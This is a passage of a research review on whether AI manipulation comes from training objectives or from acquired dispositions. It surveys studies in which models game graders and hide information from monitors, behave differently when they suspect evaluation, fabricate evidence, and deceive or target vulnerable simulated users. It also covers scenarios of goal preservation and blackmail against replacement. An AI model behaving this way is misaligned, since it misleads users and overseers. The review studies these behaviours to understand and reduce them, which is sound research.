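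The main problem with this measure is that it captures obedience. When Kowal and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove GPT-4o's safeguards, the share of cases in which it tried to promote mass murder rose from 48% to 93%. The fine-tuned model was more willing to follow a harmful instruction, but the result doesn't show whether it would manipulate anyone without being told to.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in longer conversations. Each model advised a simulated user for four turns in each of 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing where to invest retirement savings. A judge model then scored each of 15 strategies from 0 to 10, including flattery, false urgency and encouraging dependence. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of 150.

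The design inflates these scores. The tested model's prompt contains a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses. The simulated user is instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the model exploits a weakness, and the judge is instructed not to give zeros lightly. The totals are therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves without an assigned target.

Comparisons within the benchmark are more useful. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first, its average score fell by 1.41 points for encouraging dependence and by 1.03 for emotional blackmail. Changing GPT-5.4's instructions barely affected how well the simulated user resisted. This suggests that earlier training affects how a model responds to a goal, but the researchers did not vary that training.

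In an audit, a judge model labels conversations that have already taken place. This lets researchers study behavior that the model wasn't asked to produce, but the labels can be unreliable. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used was right about 95% of the time on clear examples and 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult ones. People also struggled with the difficult examples, and experts agreed with lay raters no more often than they would by chance.

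Even accurate labels may not show how much a conversation affected the user. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people ask an assistant everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the assistant had a hidden aim, such as promoting risky investments. The researchers scored the conversations with judge prompts from earlier work. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. So if a model gives fewer flagged replies after training, its language has changed, but it may still influence people as much as before.

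### Three confounds

#### Honest persuasion scored as manipulation

A measure of changed minds does not distinguish between the streaming assistant keeping a user by truthfully mentioning a cheaper plan and keeping her by lying. One check is to give the model pairs of prompts that differ only in who benefits. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user who was considering an investment asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, which developed the model, than when it was in OpenAI. Both prompts asked about the same bubble, so an unbiased forecast should not have changed.

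An experimenter could similarly tell the streaming assistant in one prompt that the company profits if the user stays, and in another that it profits if she leaves. Honest advice about her interests should be the same under both prompts.

However, this check can miss habitual manipulation, because an assistant that guilt-trips every departing user, regardless of who profits, would behave the same way under both prompts. The disposition-centered account predicts this kind of behavior, so the experiment also needs raters who look for pressure and false claims without knowing how the model was trained.

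Those raters will find some labels easier to apply than others. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI judges agreed least about which statements were misleading. But only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements and no false ones, so counting false statements would have caught nearly all the conversations with misleading ones. AI persuaders also flattered people more when those people already agreed with them, so a fair comparison between models needs users with the same starting views.

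For political opinions, *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares a model's influence on people's views with the changes seen in deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue before giving their opinion. A large difference is a reason to look for manipulation, although the model might also differ because it gives better arguments.

#### False claims that the model believes

An assistant that says an account review is required may simply be wrong about the policy. *CogManip* classifies unverified conclusions stated with certainty as fabrication, so it can count honest mistakes as manipulation.

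To check for this, the experimenter can ask the model about the policy in a separate conversation where it has nothing to gain from either answer. If it answers correctly there but tells a departing user something else, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Yue and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, MASK, that also tests for statements that contradict the model's own beliefs. The experimenter should ask several times because answers vary by chance. It also helps to ask before and after training, which may change what the model believes. A probe of the model's internal activity can provide further evidence, as in one study of persuasion training.

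This check works only for false claims. A guilt appeal can exploit someone's loneliness even if every sentence in it is true.

#### Good behavior during a suspected test

A model may also behave well because it suspects that researchers are watching. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. The models often mentioned being evaluated, and they misbehaved more when the researchers removed this awareness. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments on open-weight models in which adding or removing such remarks had little effect on the answers. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because it so often mentioned being tested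 that the results would be unreliable.

The kind of test a model suspects also affects its behavior. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied Qwen3-32B's reasoning and found that it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its abilities than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. Searching a model's reasoning for mentions of a test is not enough to rule out this effect, because the model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

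A better check is to run the same conversations under different conditions. The experimenter can make one version as realistic as possible and, in another, tell the model that it is being tested. With access to the model's internals, the experimenter can also try to suppress its recognition of the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes researchers training a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusting its internal activations so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. A related method is to change what a model believes about its grader.

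If the manipulation rate stays about the same in every version, the model's suspicion that it is being tested probably doesn't explain the result. If the rate drops when the model is told it is being tested, the ordinary version may also understate how much the model manipulates. The experimenter should repeat these comparisons after training, because training might make the model better at spotting tests. Its measured manipulation could then fall while its treatment of real users stayed the same.

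### The minimum set of outcomes

A full experiment on the two accounts should report at least five outcomes, each before and after training:

- how often the model manipulates without instructions to do so, both with and without a goal, counting refusals separately
- how much real people's beliefs and choices change, compared with the effect of an honest reply
- how much the model's advice changes when only the beneficiary changes
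- how often it makes false claims that contradict its own answers in a neutral conversation
- how much these results change when it believes it is being tested

The two accounts disagree mainly about the first outcome, so a study without human participants can still help decide between them if it rules out the three confounds. A study that measures only whether people changed their minds cannot, because a model that had learned to make better honest arguments could produce the same result. Experiments on cheating in tests or on harmful answers do not directly measure any of the five outcomes.

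## Does manipulation disappear when the objective gives no reason for it?

Very simple learners are the easiest place to start, because they have no acquired character that could explain what they do. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a game for an agent whose whole policy was a single number, which set how often it defected and how often it cooperated. The agent in effect played against its own past, because its reward depended on both its current choice and its previous one:

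| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately, but cooperating raises the next reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation represents influence because the agent gives up some reward now to improve the situation it will face next, much as a recommender might give up a few clicks to make its users more predictable.

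Krueger and colleagues trained the agent only on its current reward, which gave it no reason to cooperate. With ordinary training, it almost always learned to defect. They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many agents side by side, compares their latest rewards at regular intervals, and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents that consistently cooperated earned 0 and those that consistently defected earned −0.5, so copies of the cooperators spread. In large populations the agents often ended up cooperating, although each agent's own training still favored defection.

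This happened even when the outer loop compared agents after every round, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too and is collecting the benefit. Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, could fail without any outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last choice, so cooperation mostly earned 0 and defection mostly earned −0.5, which made cooperating look about as good as defecting.

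In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers, both centered on zero, so its best guess for each was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one number, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round. Such a guess added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduced the error in the next. Ordinary training passed this test too, but the outer loop again often failed.

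An objective can therefore appear to give no incentive for manipulation when one exists. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if the behavior would improve performance, and "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behavior given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden", and a small change to the training method can reveal it. Suppose the streaming service rewards its assistant only for accuracy, but trains twenty versions and launches the one that keeps the most subscribers. No reply is rewarded for retention, but the final choice favors any version that happens to stall users who are trying to leave.

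Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a type of article made them more interested in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often, so every recommender changed its audience to some extent. Adding an outer loop that selected recommenders only for how accurately they predicted clicks made them more accurate, but also made users' interests change faster and further. At equal accuracy, the outer loop caused larger changes only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weak learners could not exploit the incentive to change users' interests.

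One remedy was to rotate the agents among copies of the environment, so that a different agent benefited from each act of cooperation. This brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in the game but did not work well in the recommender.

The game supports the objective-centered account, because the same tiny agent behaved differently when only the selection pressure changed. It is weaker evidence that influence disappears when it is merely unrewarded, because under ordinary training the agent lost half a point each round by cooperating.

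### Taking the incentive away from a language model

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with language models in *MONA*. They studied reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In multi-step reward hacking, the model takes several actions that earn the high score only in combination.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors actions that lead to high rewards later, so it can teach a model to set up a hack in advance. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ to maximize only

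$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the outcome.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an instrumental control incentive, as Everitt and colleagues define it, over every later state and reward. MONA limits this incentive to the current step. But that step includes the overseer's approval, so a model can still gain by misleading the overseer. Under MONA, the streaming assistant would get no extra reward for befriending a user so that a guilt appeal works better later, but MONA would not stop it from flattering the user in a single reply if that raised its score.

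The experiments gave both training methods the same rewards and changed only how far back those rewards were credited to earlier steps. In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the unseen tests. The hacking strategy appeared during training with both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

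The second experiment comes closer to manipulation. The model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

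Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the text. For a Welsh applicant whom the model should accept, the rewrite presented her finances favorably. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the rewrite included a warning that her thin margin needed careful consideration. The model's score rose above the highest level possible without using nationality. The MONA model stayed at about that level, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

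The third was a grid game in which an agent earned a point for each of two boxes it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. Agents that planned several moves ahead learned to block the camera and push in both boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

In a variation on the loan task, the researchers based the approval score on outcomes by giving each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the rewrite by the copy's decision. The hack returned even under MONA, because the trained model learned to write summaries whose tone steered that decision. This resembles manipulation, since the trained model gained by slanting what another decision-maker read, although the reader was a model and not a person.

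One run of the same task suggests the opposite. The researchers mistakenly reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still did not mention it and kept hiding it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, and that this shaped what it tried. If so, a disposition limited what the reward could teach, as the disposition-centered account predicts, but the evidence comes from one unplanned run.

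Farquhar and colleagues also warn that MONA removes only the training incentive, so a model that developers have given a character may still pursue hacks that the training doesn't encourage. Their experiments could not test this, because the models started without the hacking habits that ordinary training later taught them. A model with little inclination to hack stayed that way when hacking earned no reward, as both the training-objective and disposition accounts predict.

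### Giving models different priors

To separate the accounts, researchers need models that start with different dispositions and then go through the same training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, produced such models by varying the text about AI in their training data. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on ordinary web text, including discussion of AI. Another was trained on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of generated documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems behaving well.

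Tice and colleagues then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. Others concern deception, flattery, seeking power or deliberately underperforming. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the filtered model, 51% for the model trained with misaligned documents and 9% for the model trained with aligned ones.

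These figures come from questions about scenarios that the generated documents also covered. On 1,503 other questions, the aligned documents still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but the misaligned ones left it at 40%. Memorized answers therefore can't fully explain the effect of the aligned documents.

All four models then received the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. When a prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the aligned-document model 9%. The gap had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25, partly because the ordinary model improved and partly because the new prompt helped. When the prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action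 41% of the time, not far below its rate before post-training.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents late, either only during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. The full set of results on the covered questions is as follows:

| Documents about AI | Before post-training | After, plain assistant prompt | After, prompt asking for honesty and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
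| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 47% | 42% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 74% | 48% | 43% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 1% | 14% | 9% |

Midtraining alone gave most of the benefit. Under the last prompt, it lowered the rate from 34% to 14%, about four fifths of the improvement from adding aligned documents throughout. It used a tenth as many tokens of generated text.

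In the third row, the model that read about misbehaving AI throughout its training ended at 21%, well below the 34% for the model that read no extra documents. If reading about misbehavior simply instilled a lasting tendency to misbehave, this model should have ended above 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. But the models that read the same kind of documents late ended at 42% and 43%, so the timing seems to matter, and the researchers cannot fully explain why. They could afford only one training run per condition, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

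The content of the documents mattered too. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents that described how an AI behaves in a specific dilemma. Too much of the text may have been plot and scenery, or the models may have been too small to apply a lesson from a story to a question about avoiding shutdown.

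The results show that pretraining can affect a model's choices even after substantial further training. They don't show what would happen under a clean objective, because the post-training included many examples of safe replies, which gave the models some reason to behave well. But those examples mostly dealt with dangerous or toxic requests, so they did little to directly discourage the deception and power-seeking in the scenarios. The aligned-document model even got slightly worse under the plain prompt, from 9% to 12%.

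The link to manipulation is also indirect. Choosing an answer about deception is different from deceiving someone, and the headline rate combines deception with several other kinds of misbehavior. Tice and colleagues also gave the models a personality test that included Machiavellianism, the trait closest to a readiness to manipulate. Before post-training, the aligned documents lowered Machiavellianism scores compared with ordinary text. Post-training then removed most of the differences between the models on the test's three dark traits, so the part of the prior most relevant to manipulation may be less durable than the rest.

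### Learning to cheat from honest answers

Training a model only on examples that exclude a bad behavior can still strengthen that behavior. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each had several tests, one of which was wrong. For example, the wrong test might expect 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A model can pass such a test only by adding a special case to its code, which counts as cheating in this experiment.

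The researchers first prompted the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and it wrote them in 28% of its answers. Next, they sampled ten answers per problem and removed every one that cheated, using a judge model and then checking by hand. Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 remaining honest solutions, without the prompt that encouraged cheating.

The model then cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the encouraging prompt in the training data, fine-tuning on honest solutions made the model cheat less.

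Azarbal and colleagues think the reasoning that preceded the honest code explains the difference. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the model considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect test, then wrote a correct solution. Fine-tuning taught the model to reason this way without a prompt that called for it, and on new problems the reasoning more often ended in cheating.

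The persona selection model offers a similar explanation. An assistant that thinks about passing tests when told to is merely obedient, but the same thoughts without the instruction are evidence that it is preoccupied with its score. The insecure-code experiments showed the same pattern.

The effect depended on how often a model cheated before training. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often. One commenter suggested that a model already thinking about hacks has little to learn from the reasoning in the solutions, so the honest endings affect it more. Still, in every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than leaving it in. Since this happened in other models too, the effect probably didn't come entirely from hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini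 could pick up from its own writing.

One reader of the post doubted that the examples were free of cheating. Azarbal replied that the set was small enough to inspect and that the manual check had caught two or three cases the judge had missed. Another reader asked how typical the suspicious reasoning was. In a random sample of ten examples, Azarbal found two clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven that looked innocent.

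A more serious objection concerned the claim that this training produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheating solutions. The ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged cheating, so it may mainly have taught the model to follow that prompt. The comparison therefore makes the effect of the honest data look larger than it was. Several readers also asked for a version trained on the code without the reasoning, which would show directly whether the reasoning was responsible. Azarbal agreed this would be useful, but the post does not include it.

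Turner considered the result a success for the view in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computations behind an action. One reader concluded more narrowly that training on written reasoning will plainly make similar reasoning more common, but may do so through different internal computations from the ones that first produced it. The experiment supports the claim that visible reasoning becomes more common, but does not settle whether reward strengthens the original computations. This is consistent with Turner's earlier retraction of the general claim about internal computations.

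The same method can work in reverse. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that reinforcement learning increases misbehavior less when the prompt used to generate replies encourages it less than the prompt used to update the model. The tests covered deception as well as cheating on code. The reward stayed the same, so the difference came from what the model learned from its own rewarded replies.

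Filtering out cheating examples can still work when the model that supplied them was not encouraged to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used arithmetic puzzles that a model could solve honestly or pass by rewriting the file that checked its answer. OpenAI's o4-mini supplied about 15,600 passing solutions and cheated in 1.2% of them, although no prompt had suggested it. After fine-tuning on these solutions and reinforcement learning that rewarded any pass, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on more than 96% of puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero after the same reinforcement learning.

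They also tried to correct the contaminated model by lowering the reward for cheating. Its cheating on the puzzles fell below 20%. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15%, still well above the 3% before any of this training. But cheating still earned between 0.25 and 0.75 points, compared with 1 for an honest solution and 0 for a failure. Even under the largest penalty, cheating earned more points on average than an honest attempt at any puzzle the model had less than a one in four chance of solving. The remaining cheating could therefore reflect either a lasting disposition or the remaining incentive.

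### Reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks

One of Azarbal's readers asked whether the cheating would survive ordinary reinforcement learning that never rewarded it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a post from March 2026, comes closer to answering this, though its models got their priors from documents. OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 about misbehaving AI. The third skipped this stage.

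All three versions then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. This training gave the models almost no incentive for or against manipulation, because a correct answer to a math problem earns the same reward whether or not the model would deceive a user.

On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three versions stayed in the expected order, with the aligned-document model best and the misaligned-document model worst. All three scored much higher than in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller. This is evidence against the strong objective-centered prediction that an unrewarded disposition fades almost to nothing, at least for choices close to what the documents described.

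In conversations, most of the difference disappeared, and the two document-trained versions scored about the same on all but two tests. The aligned-document model did better on a scenario in which it could blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, and the misaligned-document model did better on a set of moral dilemmas about human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version trained on no extra documents. In agentic tests, such as impossible coding tasks that gave them an incentive to cheat, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

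These results are a problem for the strong disposition-centered account, which predicts that a model's starting character will show on both trained and untrained tasks. They are less of a problem for the moderate version, because the documents may have taught the model about misbehavior without giving it a broad disposition to misbehave. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind made alignment failures more salient to the model, which could have helped it learn good behavior from later training. This would also help explain why Tice and colleagues' misaligned-document model ended below its baseline.

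Scores on every conversational test except blackmail also improved during the reinforcement learning, even though nothing in it rewarded good treatment of people. Under the objective-centered account, this could be because unrewarded misbehavior faded. But the models were also getting better at reasoning, and they may have gotten better at recognizing tests, which OpenAI did not control for.

Training on other documents may have a more lasting effect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behavior. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which specification the documents discussed. The method also substantially reduced misbehavior when models acted as agents, a setting where OpenAI had found no average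 benefit. Li and colleagues' models next received alignment training that could build on the documents, whereas OpenAI's were trained on mathematics and code. A prior may therefore last longer when later training gives the model occasions to use it, though the studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

To test whether models deceive users, OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations that reliably led to deceptive replies, had each model write the next reply, and used another model to search its reasoning for deception. The aligned-document and misaligned-document models scored about the same. Reinforcement learning may have erased a difference in how willing they were to deceive users, or the documents may never have created one. To find out which, researchers would need to start with a model that measurably manipulates people before the clean training begins, and none of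 these studies did.

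## Does rewarding influence make ordinary assistants manipulative?

Researchers have tested the reverse case more directly by rewarding ordinary assistants for influencing people. In the three main experiments, other language models played the people. The objective-centered account predicts that the assistants will learn to manipulate, while the strong disposition-centered account predicts that they will mostly treat people as before.

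### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the earliest of the three. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and trained it to win approval from simulated users in four settings:

- a user with a problem such as gambling talks to a therapy chatbot
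- a user wants to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error
- a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking
- a user asks a political question that gives away their own views

The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained the assistant on both, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

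The original model behaved well almost everywhere, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged substance abuse, theft and violence when users wanted encouragement. One simulated user, a pharmacist, was considering selling her pharmacy's medication to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. In the booking setting, it learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York given the weather.

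Most people would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Background notes described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and only these users approved of harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of the population, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice.

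The odds formula helps explain why so few users were enough, because it applies to each prompt separately. Suppose a harmful reply gains one point with a vulnerable user and loses one point with anyone else. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the model cannot tell who they are, the reply loses 0.96 points on average. If it can tell, the reply still gains one point with each vulnerable user. In a version where half the users were vulnerable but every user opened with the same messages, the model had to identify the vulnerable users from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

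In another version, the only clue to a user's vulnerability was their favorite color. Vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target vulnerable users faster than when they were described as gullible in the notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first, so it tried fewer harmful replies that training could reinforce. If so, its safety training slowed the learning but didn't prevent it.

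Adding safety data to the training did not help much. Even when it made up 75% of the mix, the therapy chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behavior. The safety examples came from other conversations, so vulnerable users still rewarded harmful encouragement just as much. The safety data did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, which could falsely reassure a developer.

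The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini look for harmful conversations, which they removed before training even if the user had approved. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. As the objective-centered account would predict, the assistant switched to another rewarded tactic that the filter was less likely to catch.

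The results in the therapy and political settings are harder to attribute. The filter removed many harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. Similarly, in the coding experiment described earlier, GPT-4o-mini learned to cheat from honest solutions. The disposition-centered account can explain the therapy and political results if the borderline examples made the model more likely to adopt a character who indulges users. But those examples also earned high ratings, so the reward may have pushed the model in the same direction.

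Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful under this training. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who followed harmful advice always had a good experience. The study therefore shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would with real users.

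### Large percentage increases from low starting rates

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on the preferences of a simulated audience. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each wrote two sales pitches for a product, two statements for a political candidate, or two social media posts about a news story. GPT-4o-mini played twenty audience members, who each picked the version they preferred. One training method taught the model to reproduce the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. A second method also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou prompted the models to stay truthful.

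GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories for harmful content. The table gives the share of messages it flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

| Harmful content | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
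| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Populist rhetoric | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
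| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

In the largest increase, 189%, the number of Qwen's 1,024 posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49. Llama's disinformation fell from about 80 posts to 57, even though its trained version won more often than the original. For sales pitches, training on winners raised Qwen's win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the number of pitches with misleading claims rose by 57%, from about 9 to 15. If the reward for persuasion were the whole explanation, harmful content should have tracked win rates more closely.

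El and Zou then repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims still rose, by averages of 19% and 18%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by 6%. Social media disinformation fell in three of the four model and method combinations but rose 77% in the fourth. El and Zou suggest that exaggerated marketing appeals to almost everyone, while the appeal of other tactics depends on details of a person's life and outlook.

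The study has no comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the changes may come from fine-tuning itself. Some flagged messages may also contain mistakes rather than deliberate deception. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not name a material, and another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news article was at least 78. The simulated audience judged only the messages, so it could not check them against the source and penalize such errors.

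Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This suggests that success with simulated customers can carry over to real people, but not that the misleading claims caused their preference.

### Inventing evidence in court

In the closest published test, models' claims can be checked against a fixed record. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,221 cases from an existing persuasion game based on criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. The model being trained plays the prosecutor and sees a numbered list of evidence. A second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the juror and sees only what the prosecutor presents. After each of three rounds, the juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty.

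If $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability and $\mu_3$ the final one, the prosecutor's reward is

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f,$$

where $r_f$ is a small bonus for writing in the required format. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the prosecutor's claims are true. The prompt tells the prosecutor to be honest, but it also tells the juror that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is always true. This makes invented evidence more effective than it would be with a juror who could check it.

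Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 100 steps. Against the stubborn juror, the average rise in the probability of guilt grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims increased from about one per game to more than six. By the end, nearly every game with the stubborn juror contained at least one fabricated claim, compared with 73% of games with the neutral juror.

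In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45%. The trained 4B model then said that investigators had found surveillance video from a public house and a confession in one defendant's handwriting. Neither was in the evidence, and the case predates surveillance video.

The models also fabricated more in games they had not trained on, where they played a seller persuading a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient. The 8B model's fabrications more than doubled. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, showed a similar pattern in the courtroom.

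Wei and colleagues counted tactics using a list of 42 persuasion strategies, and classed 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned strategies are either distortive, such as false information and false promises, or coercive, such as threats and impersonating an authority. The average number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. Human annotators agreed with the judge model's labels for these strategies 95% of the time on 30 conversations.

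The classification does not always match this report's definition of manipulation. The 31 "aligned" strategies include time pressure, cues that work unconsciously, and appeals to guilt or fear, which Akbulut and colleagues' study counted as manipulative. Conversely, the "belief coercion" category includes telling the juror that the probability of guilt is now over 90%, which may be pushy without bypassing anyone's judgment. The fabrication count is therefore better evidence of manipulation than the total number of misaligned strategies.

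#### Honest arguments also earned rewards

A reward can favor manipulation without making it the only way to score well. Wei and colleagues generated 8,800 games with the two Qwen models, using prompts that encouraged a wide range of strategies. They measured how strongly the use of each strategy was associated with the juror's final belief, after adjusting for the model, the prompt and the strength of the case. Misrepresenting evidence, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive associations, but so did some aligned strategies, including logical appeals.

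These are correlations, so they don't show that a strategy caused the juror's belief to change. The trial of the two men provides an example of honest persuasion. A version of the 4B model also trained against misaligned strategies argued from the recorded evidence, citing the clothes under the bed, the locked room and the defendants' false denials. The juror's estimate of the probability of guilt rose to 35% after one round and 82% after two.

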